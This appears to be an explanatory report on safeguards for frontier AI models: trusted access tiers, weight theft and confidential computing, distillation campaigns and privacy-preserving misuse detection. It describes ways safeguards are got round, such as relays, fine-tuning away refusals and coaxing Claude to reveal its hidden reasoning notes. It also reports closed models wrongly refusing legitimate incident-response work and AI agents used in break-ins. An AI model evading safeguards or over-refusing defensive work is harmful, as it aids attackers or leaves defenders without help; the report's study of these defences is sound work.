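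Unauthorised use is not necessarily an attack. Anthropic's September 2026 report described notable misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case, of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic had also put safeguards on Mythos, and it can report only the misuse it noticed.

OpenAI lets the public use GPT-6 Astra but varies its safeguards by user. Red organisations get fewer refusals, while Blue members get the same standard safeguards as ordinary customers, though OpenAI says it is working to change that. The public can therefore use Astra for ordinary work, but anyone who gets around the safeguards can use its dangerous abilities without a membership. People without access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview cannot misuse it this way, but they cannot use it for harmless work either. OpenAI's approach therefore depends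 on refusals and filters as well as identity checks, whereas Anthropic's depends more on identity checks and its partners' security.

### Customers behind the customer

A relay lets people use a model without having their own identity checked. Its operator opens an account, forwards other people's prompts through it and passes back the answers. The developer sees only one customer and doesn't know who is asking the questions, even if the account holder's passport is genuine, the login is valid and the connection is encrypted.

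One platform gave life scientists access to Claude from unsupported countries. Underground sellers who replace blocked accounts free of charge treat bans as a business expense.

A relay is more damaging when the account has special permissions. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or pass on outsiders' requests, and lets them use their access only for their own organisation's security work. By default, customers who connect their own programs to GPT-6 Cyber must also send requests from network addresses on an approved list. That should block requests made with a stolen access key from an unlisted address. It would not stop a relay inside an approved customer's network, or an employee who types in a friend's questions. To catch either, OpenAI would have to notice that the requests did not fit the customer's work.

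Some businesses have good reasons to use these models on behalf of clients. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the partners that OpenAI says will use them to protect customers. A security firm can reach many hospitals and small companies that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then depends on the firm to know its clients and to confirm that they agreed to the work.

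### The same checks in biology

OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science research when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Vetted customers could apply for a less restricted version, which would still refuse to help make weapons. Anthropic favours the same approach for its most advanced biological capabilities.

In one respect, identity checks are more useful in biology than in computer security, because serious laboratory work usually takes place in an institution that an AI developer can contact and that may have its own safety committee. But the institution may itself be developing biological weapons, as Biopreparat was, and would then vouch for its own staff.

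In biology, a DNA supplier that screens its orders may catch someone whom the AI developer wrongly approved. Shevlane also notes calls for built-in locks on DNA-printing machines as the machines become more common. Most cyberattacks lack a later check like the supplier's, because an approved user who receives a working attack program needs no further supplier.

### What honest users pay

Because attackers are probably a small minority of applicants, even a good check will turn away far more honest people than dishonest ones. If 20 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, a check that stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones will stop 18 attackers, admit two, and reject 499 honest applicants. A stricter check might stop one more attacker but reject hundreds more honest applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the tier unlocks, which is a reason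 to be strict about Red and more relaxed about Blue.

OpenAI admits that a fault in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' Blue access, and it made them apply again without any guarantee of approval. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a member since April whose work address did not qualify for the new account protection. On the advice of OpenAI's support staff, the member opened a personal account and passed the Persona check, but was then told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. This is one person's account, but such cases are hard to resolve because OpenAI's rules don't let support staff overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes it harder for impostors to learn how to pass, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise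 of clear and objective criteria. Applicants in some regions cannot get access at all because Daybreak is not available there.

Approved users may still find the model unhelpful. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think Blue's limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2.0% completion rate partly supports their complaint, at least for advanced work. An independent researcher who needs more than Blue offers must normally join or form an organisation to apply for Red.

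The best-known case of AI models refusing to help a defender followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's investigators needed to analyze what the agents had left behind. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it. The investigators turned to open-weight models, which they could use without asking a provider to trust them.

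In August OpenAI conceded that its filters "can also block legitimate defensive work" and offered Daybreak as the remedy, arguing that approved defenders should get strong models before attackers use similar ones at scale. More than 70 companies had made a related argument in a July letter, claiming that open-weight models strengthen defence and help people develop safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely for safeguards. His objection concerns the wider effects of publishing weights and does not help an investigator whose request a closed model has refused.

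OpenAI's remedy would help in such an emergency if the victim had already joined, since Blue covers incident response and malware analysis. A company that applies after discovering intruders has to wait for identity checks and a review while the intruders may still be inside. Large organisations can arrange access in advance, as they already do with outside security firms. Smaller ones often don't realise they need such help until something has gone wrong, and an open-weight model may then be the only capable one they can use that day.

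## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A developer can refuse an applicant trusted access to a model, but it cannot control how a thief uses a stolen copy. The thief can run the model without identity checks, classifiers or logs, and banning the thief's accounts does not disable the copy.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a stolen model retains this training because it is part of the weights. This offers little protection, because the thief can train the model further. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have removed such refusals with relatively few training examples and left the model's abilities intact. The developer may soon fix a weakness that lets someone trick a hosted model into answering, but a thief who has retrained a stolen model keeps a version that never refuses and can give it to others.

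Weight security keeps people from copying a model, but it does not tell a harmful customer from a harmless one.

### RAND's five security levels

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from RAND's 2024 report on weight theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers identified 38 methods of attack, mostly by looking for cases in which attackers had used them against other computer systems. RAND sorts the methods, which go as far as a military takeover, into nine categories.

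The experts also estimated how likely each of the five ranks of attacker would be to succeed with each method. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software that runs the model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, so the figures are better for comparing attackers than for predicting a theft.

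Each security level's measures are designed to stop a particular class of attacker. SL1, against amateurs, consists of basic, off-the-shelf protection. SL5, against the most capable states, requires advanced isolation from outside networks, and some of its measures did not yet exist in usable form in 2024. Isolation is particularly difficult for a commercial model because customers expect to reach it over the internet at any hour.

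RAND urged developers to start by keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and hardening the programs that use them so that nobody can copy the weights out. It also recommended having outsiders test their security by attacking it, along with programmes against insider threats, overlapping defences and confidential computing. None of these measures was in wide use at the time, although RAND thought developers could put all of them in place within a year.

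### The 262 controls of Level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, lists 262 controls for one level of the scale. They are meant to counter 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals or insiders. RAND adapted the controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which American government agencies already use, so many security staff and auditors will recognise them. A developer can introduce the controls gradually, and RAND estimates that the whole set would take six to 12 months.

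The list is long because a thief needs only one method that works. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2% chance of success with each of 31 methods. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%. Cutting each chance to 0.2% lowers the overall chance to about 6%. But if the developer neglects one method and leaves it with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance rises to about 53%.

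Overlapping defences reduce the risk from each method. If a thief must get past three independent barriers, with a 20% chance at each, the chance of passing all three is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Real barriers are rarely independent, since an administrator's stolen login may open several at once. This is one reason RAND wants fewer people to have access.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to a Reuters account of the story in Daily Sabah, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it independently, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

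Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal. Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that governments and companies needed to keep cooperating. In a risk report in August, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its security could not counter sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers who use advanced techniques. It said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either.

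The claim that Anthropic falls short of SL4 is therefore well supported, because the company has conceded the main point. The claim that the two companies are slightly below SL3 has weaker support, because it depends on unnamed sources, Rosen's judgement and assessments that outsiders cannot read, although Anthropic's admission about insiders is consistent with it. A developer that began work on RAND's 262 controls on the day they appeared would finish between February and August 2027, so a gap in December 2026 does not by itself show neglect.

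Moving beyond SL3 would cost the companies money and slow down researchers who need to adjust a model every day. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the story, explains that the higher levels require developers to disconnect systems from outside networks, control their suppliers strictly and restrict what employees can reach. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the government should require them to do much more. Her view has some force, because a company that slows its research for security loses ground to competitors that do not.

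### Making a large file slow to steal

Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes them easier to guard than most secrets. A developer can limit how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model has *N* parameters (individual weights) of *b* bytes each, and at most *R* bytes may leave each day, then sending out the whole file takes at least

*T* = *N* × *b* / *R* days.

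A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If outbound data is limited to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights out takes 100 days. Without a limit, a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer them in about 13 minutes.

During those 100 days the developer has many chances to notice the theft, and it may release a better model before the thief has finished. The thief could settle for a less precise copy that stores each parameter in half a byte, but stealing it would still take 50 days.

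Ordinary answers fit under such a limit because text is compact. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes hold 2.5 billion tokens. But a large service runs many copies of the model. If 100 groups of machines may each send out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls all of them can take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in one day. The developer therefore has to monitor the total data sent as well as the amount from each group, and someone has to investigate unusual amounts.

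A limit on network traffic does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk. It also does little to protect small secrets. An engineer can memorise the main features of a model's architecture. RAND has drawn up a parallel five-level scale for protecting the research ideas behind models, with 44 methods of attack. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, and a thief who has already copied an encrypted model needs only the key to decrypt it.

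### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing is meant to keep both the key and the readable weights away from everyone, including the people who run the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model this way. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights *w* with a data key *d*, which gives the ciphertext *c* = E(*d*, *w*). It then encrypts *d* itself with another key, *k*, which stays in a separate key service. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
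2. The machine that will run the model starts in a protected mode. Its hardware reserves an area of memory that even the operating system cannot read, and switches off the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program.
3. As the machine starts, a security chip measures each piece of software. It does so with a hash function H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. For each new piece *p*, the chip combines the previous fingerprint with the new software: *m*_new = H(*m*_old, *p*). A change to any piece changes the final value.
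4. The program in the protected area creates a fresh key pair. The hardware then issues a signed attestation that contains the final fingerprint and the program's new public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both are right, it decrypts *d*, encrypts it again with the program's new public key and sends it back. It also records the request, so that staff can look for unusual ones later.
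6. The program uses its private key to recover *d*, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model. Answers leave the area, but the weights do not.

Without the public key in the attestation, a dishonest operator could show the key service a genuine attestation from an honest machine and ask for the key to be sent to another address. The key service encrypts *d* with the public key in the signed statement, so only the program that made the matching private key can decrypt the reply.

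The weights also have to reach the specialised chips that do most of the calculation, usually graphics processors. Some of these, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode and can decrypt data internally. Others need the main processor to send them unencrypted data over a connection inside the machine, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight".

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a compromise for such chips. Most of the software stays outside the protected area, where engineers can change it often. A small program called a loader holds the decrypted weights and accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and a secure server has signed. Because it is small, the loader is easier to check than the whole system. But Anthropic could not yet share encrypted memory with its AI chips, so it still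 relied on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that keeps customers' work separate.

### Who still has to be trusted

The developer must trust the chip maker to protect the private key that signs attestations, because anyone who obtains it can forge a statement that a hostile machine is safe. The developer must also trust that the chip maker built the measurement and isolation features correctly, and that nobody who handled the hardware tampered with it before it reached the data centre.

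The people who write and build the approved program must also be trusted, because the program can read the weights and could send them out. An attestation shows that the machine is running the approved program, but not that the program is harmless. Reviewers can read the source code, and they can build the program themselves and check that the result matches the version on the machine, which would expose anything secretly added during the build.

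Security also depends on who can change the key service's rules. If a cloud company hosts the service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the rules and then use the service to decrypt the weights. The developer can run the service on its own machines, but then has to secure them and their connections. For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends creating the key inside the protected area and never letting it leave. That is harder to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

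Protected hardware can also have flaws that let an attacker infer secrets from the side effects of a calculation or read them by tampering with the machine.

The Pattern Labs design covers only inference. After ordinary training, a readable copy of the weights exists outside the protected area, and researchers may need it for further work. Staff can destroy that copy after encrypting the model, or train the model in protected hardware as well. A forgotten backup of the readable weights would undo all six steps. A thief can also keep the encrypted file and hope the encryption fails one day.

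Progress has been slower than RAND hoped. RAND called confidential computing feasible within a year, but just over a year later, in June 2025, Anthropic was still describing its own work as early research. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues reported projects by Microsoft with OpenAI and by Amazon with Anthropic, but still saw a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. They also wanted a common format for attestations and better measurements of how much the protection slows a model down.

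A small circle of specialists wrote much of this advice. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, helped write RAND's 2024 report and the agenda by Gekker and colleagues. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote the confidential computing paper with Anthropic. Irregular sells security tests to AI developers, as Gekker and colleagues disclose. The advice may well be right, but these documents do not independently confirm one another.

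Confidential computing can also hide customers' prompts from the company that hosts the model, but it does not screen those prompts unless the approved program includes a check on requests. Anthropic has raised the possibility of having the loader run the model only after a safety classifier has signed the request.

### Calculating without decrypting

Two mathematical methods keep readable weights off the host's machine. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. A toy version of RSA, an old public-key method, shows how. It encrypts a number by raising it to the third power and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Someone who knows only these two results can multiply them and keep the remainder again, which gives 17. The owner decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the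 remainder once more, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4.

These numbers are far too small to be secure, and plain RSA only allows multiplication, while running a language model also requires addition. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both, but they hide each number by mixing in random noise, which grows with every operation. Before the noise makes the result unreadable, the computer has to run a step that reduces it, and this step takes a lot of computation. The encrypted numbers also take up much more space than the originals.

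A developer could use homomorphic encryption to run a model on rented machines without trusting the chip maker or the cloud company. It would send encrypted weights to the machines, receive encrypted answers, and decrypt those answers for its customers. The obstacle is speed. A thousandfold slowdown, for example, would turn a ten-second answer into one that takes nearly three hours. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that the method was not yet mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed inference requires.

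Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number between two or more computers. Suppose one weight is 7. Server A holds 12 and server B holds −5, which add up to 7. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, A computes 60 and B computes −25, which add up to 35. A real system picks the shares from a fixed range of numbers so that each share looks random on its own, and a thief who copies everything on one server therefore learns nothing about the weights.

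The servers also have to keep later results split, because those would reveal information about the weights. Multiplying two split numbers takes more work. If the weight is *w*₁ + *w*₂ and the other number is *x*₁ + *x*₂, their product includes *w*₁*x*₂ and *w*₂*x*₁, and neither server has both parts of either term. The servers have to exchange masked messages to calculate these terms, and they have to do this in layer after layer of the model. If each token took 500 rounds of messages at two milliseconds a round, the waiting alone would add a second per token, or more than eight minutes for a 500-token answer.

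Multi-party computation requires trusting the servers' owners not to combine their shares, instead of trusting a chip. It gives little protection if the same administrator controls both servers, so it is more effective when a separate organisation runs one of them. For large models, developers are concentrating on confidential computing because it lets the AI chips work with ordinary numbers.

### A sealed module for the weights

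Gekker and colleagues doubt that protected areas on general-purpose processors can withstand attacks by the most capable states, because these areas depend on dozens of components and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. They propose a secure weight module, a dedicated device that would store a model and do all its calculations inside a tamper-resistant case.

Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that use a key on request but never release it. The proposed module would protect a model's weights the same way, although it would need a full AI processor instead of a fairly simple chip. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, mainly to run the model. Engineers would write the weights once into a memory separate from the one for prompts and answers, and the fixed pathways between the two could not carry the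 weights out. An independent monitor would check that the chip performed only valid operations. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its secrets.

This is the proposal closest to the built-in lock of a nuclear weapon, because a thief who stole the device and forced it open should not get a working model. The device is also simple enough that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that certain leaks cannot happen, which is impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

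Nobody has built such a module. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that protection against tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete device to take several years. They suggest it should slow a model down by less than 10%. A sealed device is also harder to repair, and each update to its software changes the fingerprint that outsiders check. The module would protect the weights only once they were inside, so the developer would still have to guard them during training and transfer to the module.

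### Copying a model through its answers

A model that nobody can copy still has to answer its customers, and they can use the answers to train another model. Anthropic describes campaigns of this kind by seven Chinese companies in 2026. It accepts distillation as a normal research method but objects to covert copying on an industrial scale, usually through false accounts. For five of the companies it gives the number of exchanges it observed. The daily averages below follow from its totals, on the assumption that "May to July" means all 92 days:

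| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic made these attributions itself. It says it has high confidence in them, but it competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. The totals also do not equal the number of training examples. For instance, most of Zhipu's traffic was requests to clean up material it had already collected.

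Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost three million exchanges with Claude a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot presented Claude's replies as the work of its own model, Kimi, and both companies saved exchanges for training. An encrypted connection to Moonshot would not have prevented this, because Moonshot could decrypt whatever its customers sent. SenseTime bought recorded conversations with Claude on the resale market, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations.

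Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against distillation. If replies to Alibaba's accounts had averaged seven kilobytes, they would have totaled about a terabyte, the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. That data would have left as ordinary answers spread over thousands of accounts. Confidential computing and the secure weight module also offer little protection against distillation, which Gekker and colleagues call an open problem for many uses of AI. They suggest giving customers less detail about how the model chose its words, adding noise to the output and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. The first two would also make the model somewhat less useful to honest customers.

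Anthropic has already tried to withhold the most valuable part of Claude's output, the notes in which it reasons through a problem before answering. These notes are especially good training material, so Anthropic keeps them encrypted and gives customers a summary. Moonshot and DeepSeek still got Claude to write the notes out again in readable form. They didn't have to break the encryption, because Claude needs to read its own notes to continue a conversation. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the notes. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

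Distillation is worse than theft in some respects, because the copier gets only an imitation of the original model and has to supply both a model to train and the computing power to train it, while a thief gets the whole model at once. But Anthropic says that distillation can greatly improve a model's programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic also found in its own research that the copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject, though its report gives no figures for this. If the finding holds, a classifier that blocks every question about viruses would still let through much of the reasoning that makes a model useful to a virologist, and the copy would not inherit the original's safeguards.

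The companies in these cases want better products, and Anthropic does not accuse them of planning attacks. But several of them publish the weights of their models, so an ability copied from a closed model through distillation may end up in a file that anyone can download, including malicious actors.

Defences against distillation resemble trusted access more than encryption. Anthropic looks for signs that many accounts belong to one organisation, uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. These measures had some effect on Zhipu, which gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, when the safeguards spoiled its results. Zhipu then switched to a leading model from another American developer and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade that model's answers, because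 its staff judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

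## Detecting misuse when prompts are encrypted

Anthropic noticed the copying campaigns and the scientists on the resale platform because it could examine customers' prompts, Claude's answers and how accounts behaved over time. Many businesses have legitimate reasons to want a connection that hides all this from the provider, but it would have hidden those users too.

### From a score to an investigation

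Checking for misuse usually starts with a classifier. Developers train it on text labelled harmful or harmless so that it can score new text, for instance from 0 to 1. The provider picks a threshold, and the classifier flags or blocks whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more innocent ones. A classifier that checks prompts can act before the model answers, and one that checks answers can stop the model partway through.

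Such a classifier usually evaluates one exchange at a time, so it can miss a project split into ordinary requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another, later conversation. A network administrator might ask any of these questions.

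Account-level review considers an account's requests together. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and that attackers are three times as likely as honest users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 3 in 100,000, which is too low to justify action. Ten different such questions, if independent, would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, raising the chance to about 37%. But if an attacker asks each question from a different account, the chance for each account is still only about 3 in 100,000.

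The 37% is too high for real traffic because the questions are not independent. A professional security tester may ask all ten in a normal week. So a person usually has to review the case, compare it with payment details and related accounts, and decide whether to ban the user. Agents make this harder. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), an AI agent in one operation against roughly 50 organisations assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

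### Ten thousand false alarms

Attackers are as rare among users as among applicants for trusted access, so even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Take an invented case of 10 million conversations about biology, 100 of them harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It raises 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. In general, if a share *p* of conversations is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *t* of the harmful ones and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of correct flags is

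*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

At 15 minutes per flag, one investigator would need about 2,500 hours to review them all, which is well over a year of full-time work. Identity checks can shorten the list. If knowing which users work at established laboratories lets the provider dismiss nine in ten false alarms, about 1,000 false alarms remain. Reviewing all the remaining flags would then take about seven weeks, and roughly 9% of them would be correct.

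This assumes that the identity checks clear none of the 95 real cases. If 30 of those came from people with genuine credentials, the investigators would clear them, and only about 6% of the remaining flags would be real cases. Cutting the classifier's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would shorten the list just as much without the risk of clearing real cases, though this may be hard when honest and harmful requests use the same words.

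With either remedy, more than 90% of flags are still wrong. Automatically banning every flagged user would therefore mostly ban innocent people, so the provider has to distinguish misuse from false alarms, usually by reading the conversation.

### Who gets to read

Providers and customers can divide up the reading in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who can read the conversation | What it tends to miss | Who could abuse the view |
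|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps logs | The provider's systems; its staff or contractors during a review | Projects split between providers; well-disguised purposes | Staff, intruders, and governments that demand the logs |
| Provider deletes logs at once | The provider's systems while they handle the request | Projects split over many requests; slow changes in a stolen account | Whoever controls the live system |
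| Customer stores logs, provider's software scans them | The customer and the scanning software | Misuse by the customer itself | The customer's managers; whoever controls the software |
| Classifier runs in protected hardware and reports only flags | The user and the protected program | Whatever the classifier scores as harmless | Whoever decides what the classifier looks for |
| Customer hosts the model | The customer | Whatever the customer chooses not to log or report | The customer |

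Readable logs pose an everyday risk. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations to judge answer quality. They did not see usernames, but OpenAI admitted that its filtering might let some personal details through. That project was unrelated to safety, but OpenAI also uses outside firms for safety reviews. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* limits those firms to samples of flagged content, which they may keep only while the review lasts.

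Under zero data retention, the provider deletes its logs immediately, which removes the history that account-level review needs. The provider's computers still read every prompt to answer it, and a classifier can still block it. The platform that sold dozens of life scientists access to Claude used a service with zero data retention.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

When businesses and programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Customers can apply for zero data retention. The one standing exception is images that OpenAI's scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps so that staff can review and report them.

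OpenAI can also withdraw the privilege for particular models and customers. In the milder version, it stores the customer's content in encrypted form, and people can't review it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI can instead keep the content its classifiers flag and let people read it, if it thinks this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. In both cases, it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. Honest customers need that notice, but it also gives dishonest ones a chance to stop or move elsewhere.

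OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns of misuse without an archive that OpenAI's staff can open. Conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that the customer controls. Automated systems examine related conversations together. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert.

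In June 2026, Anthropic initially took the opposite approach, requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with no opt-out, even for customers whose contracts promised zero retention. It argued that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it could not catch misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that business customers objected and OpenAI then offered the alternative.

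Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise in September, and a public beta followed in November. Customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for attempts to develop biological or hacking capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the software makes occasional 15-minute scans, and that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. Non-enterprise subscribers remain under the June rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

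The two companies thus now take similar approaches with large customers. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In his view, zero retention only moves the burden of investigating to the customer.

Sending the details of an alert only to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's access key. A bank would want to know about the theft, and its security team could tell an intruder from a colleague. But if the customer is a front company building a weapon, the alert would show it what the software had noticed, while the provider would see only that something had happened. The provider could still suspend the account, but at the error rates in the biology example, it would nearly always be suspending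 someone innocent.

OpenAI lets customers share their records to support an appeal. Honest customers have a reason to do so, which makes a refusal slightly suspicious, though a law firm or hospital may be forbidden to share them. A guilty customer could also hand over doctored records. The provider could detect such changes by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each conversation, mixed with a random value so that nobody can guess the text from the fingerprint.

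Sometimes a cloud company, rather than the model's developer, reviews prompts for misuse. To use Claude Fable 5.1 through AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a customer ordinarily has to let AWS keep prompts and answers for human safety review, but need not share them with Anthropic. Under the new scheme, too, Amazon and Google run the safeguards for the services they manage. If an attacker has accounts with both, each company may hold only part of the evidence.

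### A classifier inside the sealed machine

Confidential computing offers a stricter version, because it can hide a conversation from the provider while the model is working on it. In outline:

1. After checking the machine's attestation, the user's software encrypts the prompt for the approved program, which includes both the model and the classifier.
2. The program decrypts the prompt, classifies it and, if the score is low enough, answers it.
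3. The answer leaves in encrypted form. If the classifier objects, a short flag leaves too, with a category, a severity and an account number.
4. To recognise a project spread over weeks, the program saves an encrypted summary of the account's history, which only an approved program can open later.

The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how Apple and Meta already process some AI requests in sealed machines. OpenAI began a closed test of what it calls Private Inference in November 2026. The Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) presents it as the companion to Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI had begun to roll out in September. How the two fit together is unclear from outside, because OpenAI had not disclosed the technical method when IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported on the test.

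The hard part is deciding who may inspect the classifier. Users can't learn from an attestation what the approved program looks for. A provider, or a government pressuring one, could add a category for strikes or protests, and the flags alone would then reveal who had discussed them. Publishing the classifier would expose such a change, but it would also let attackers test their wording in private until a request passed. Independent auditors could examine the classifier in secret and sign its fingerprint, so that users would have to trust the auditors instead of the provider. The auditors would need to work quickly, because providers change classifiers whenever attackers find a way past them.

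In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems. He leads OpenAI's work on this technology, so the admission carries some weight. Appeals are difficult because the person deciding them can't read the conversation unless the user shares it.

Some designs would also hide the user's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance has published an announcement of OpenPCC, a standard meant to keep customers anonymous and hide their prompts and answers from everyone involved in running the service. Anonymity would appeal to a whistleblower, but it removes both the account history and the identity check. In the biology example, the investigators would again face 10,000 false alarms, without knowing which users triggered them.

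Customers who host the model themselves can have the most privacy. NVIDIA describes an arrangement in which the developer's encrypted weights run in protected hardware on the customer's premises. The developer sees neither prompts nor answers, and the customer decides what the system may log. The developer could still build a classifier into the sealed program to block harmful requests, but it might not learn of the blocked attempts, so a patient customer could keep trying.

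### Checking a DNA order without reading it

Engineers have already built a way to screen DNA orders without revealing them to the checker. Companies that make DNA to order want to refuse dangerous sequences, but their customers regard their orders as trade secrets, and a public list of the most dangerous sequences would be useful to an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss non-profit foundation, hides both the order and the list.

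The DNA company's computer cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, down to 30 letters long, and turns each piece into a number *x* by a public rule. It then raises *x* to a secret random power *r* and sends *x*^*r* to a group of servers that each hold part of a secret key *k*. Together the servers return *x*^*rk*, and *x* stays hidden from them. The company's computer removes *r*, which leaves *x*^*k*, and sends this to a database that stores *h*^*k* for every hazardous piece *h*. If *x*^*k* matches a stored value, the order contains a hazard.

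A toy version uses only the remainders after dividing by 23. Let *x* be 2, *r* be 3 and *k* be 5. The company's computer sends 2^3 = 8. The servers raise 8 to the fifth power, which leaves 16. The company's computer raises 16 to the fourth power, which here undoes the third power, and gets 9. The database already holds 9 for the hazard whose number is 2, because 2^5 also leaves 9. In the real system the numbers are so large that nobody can work backwards, and someone who stole the database could not test guesses against it without the key servers' help.

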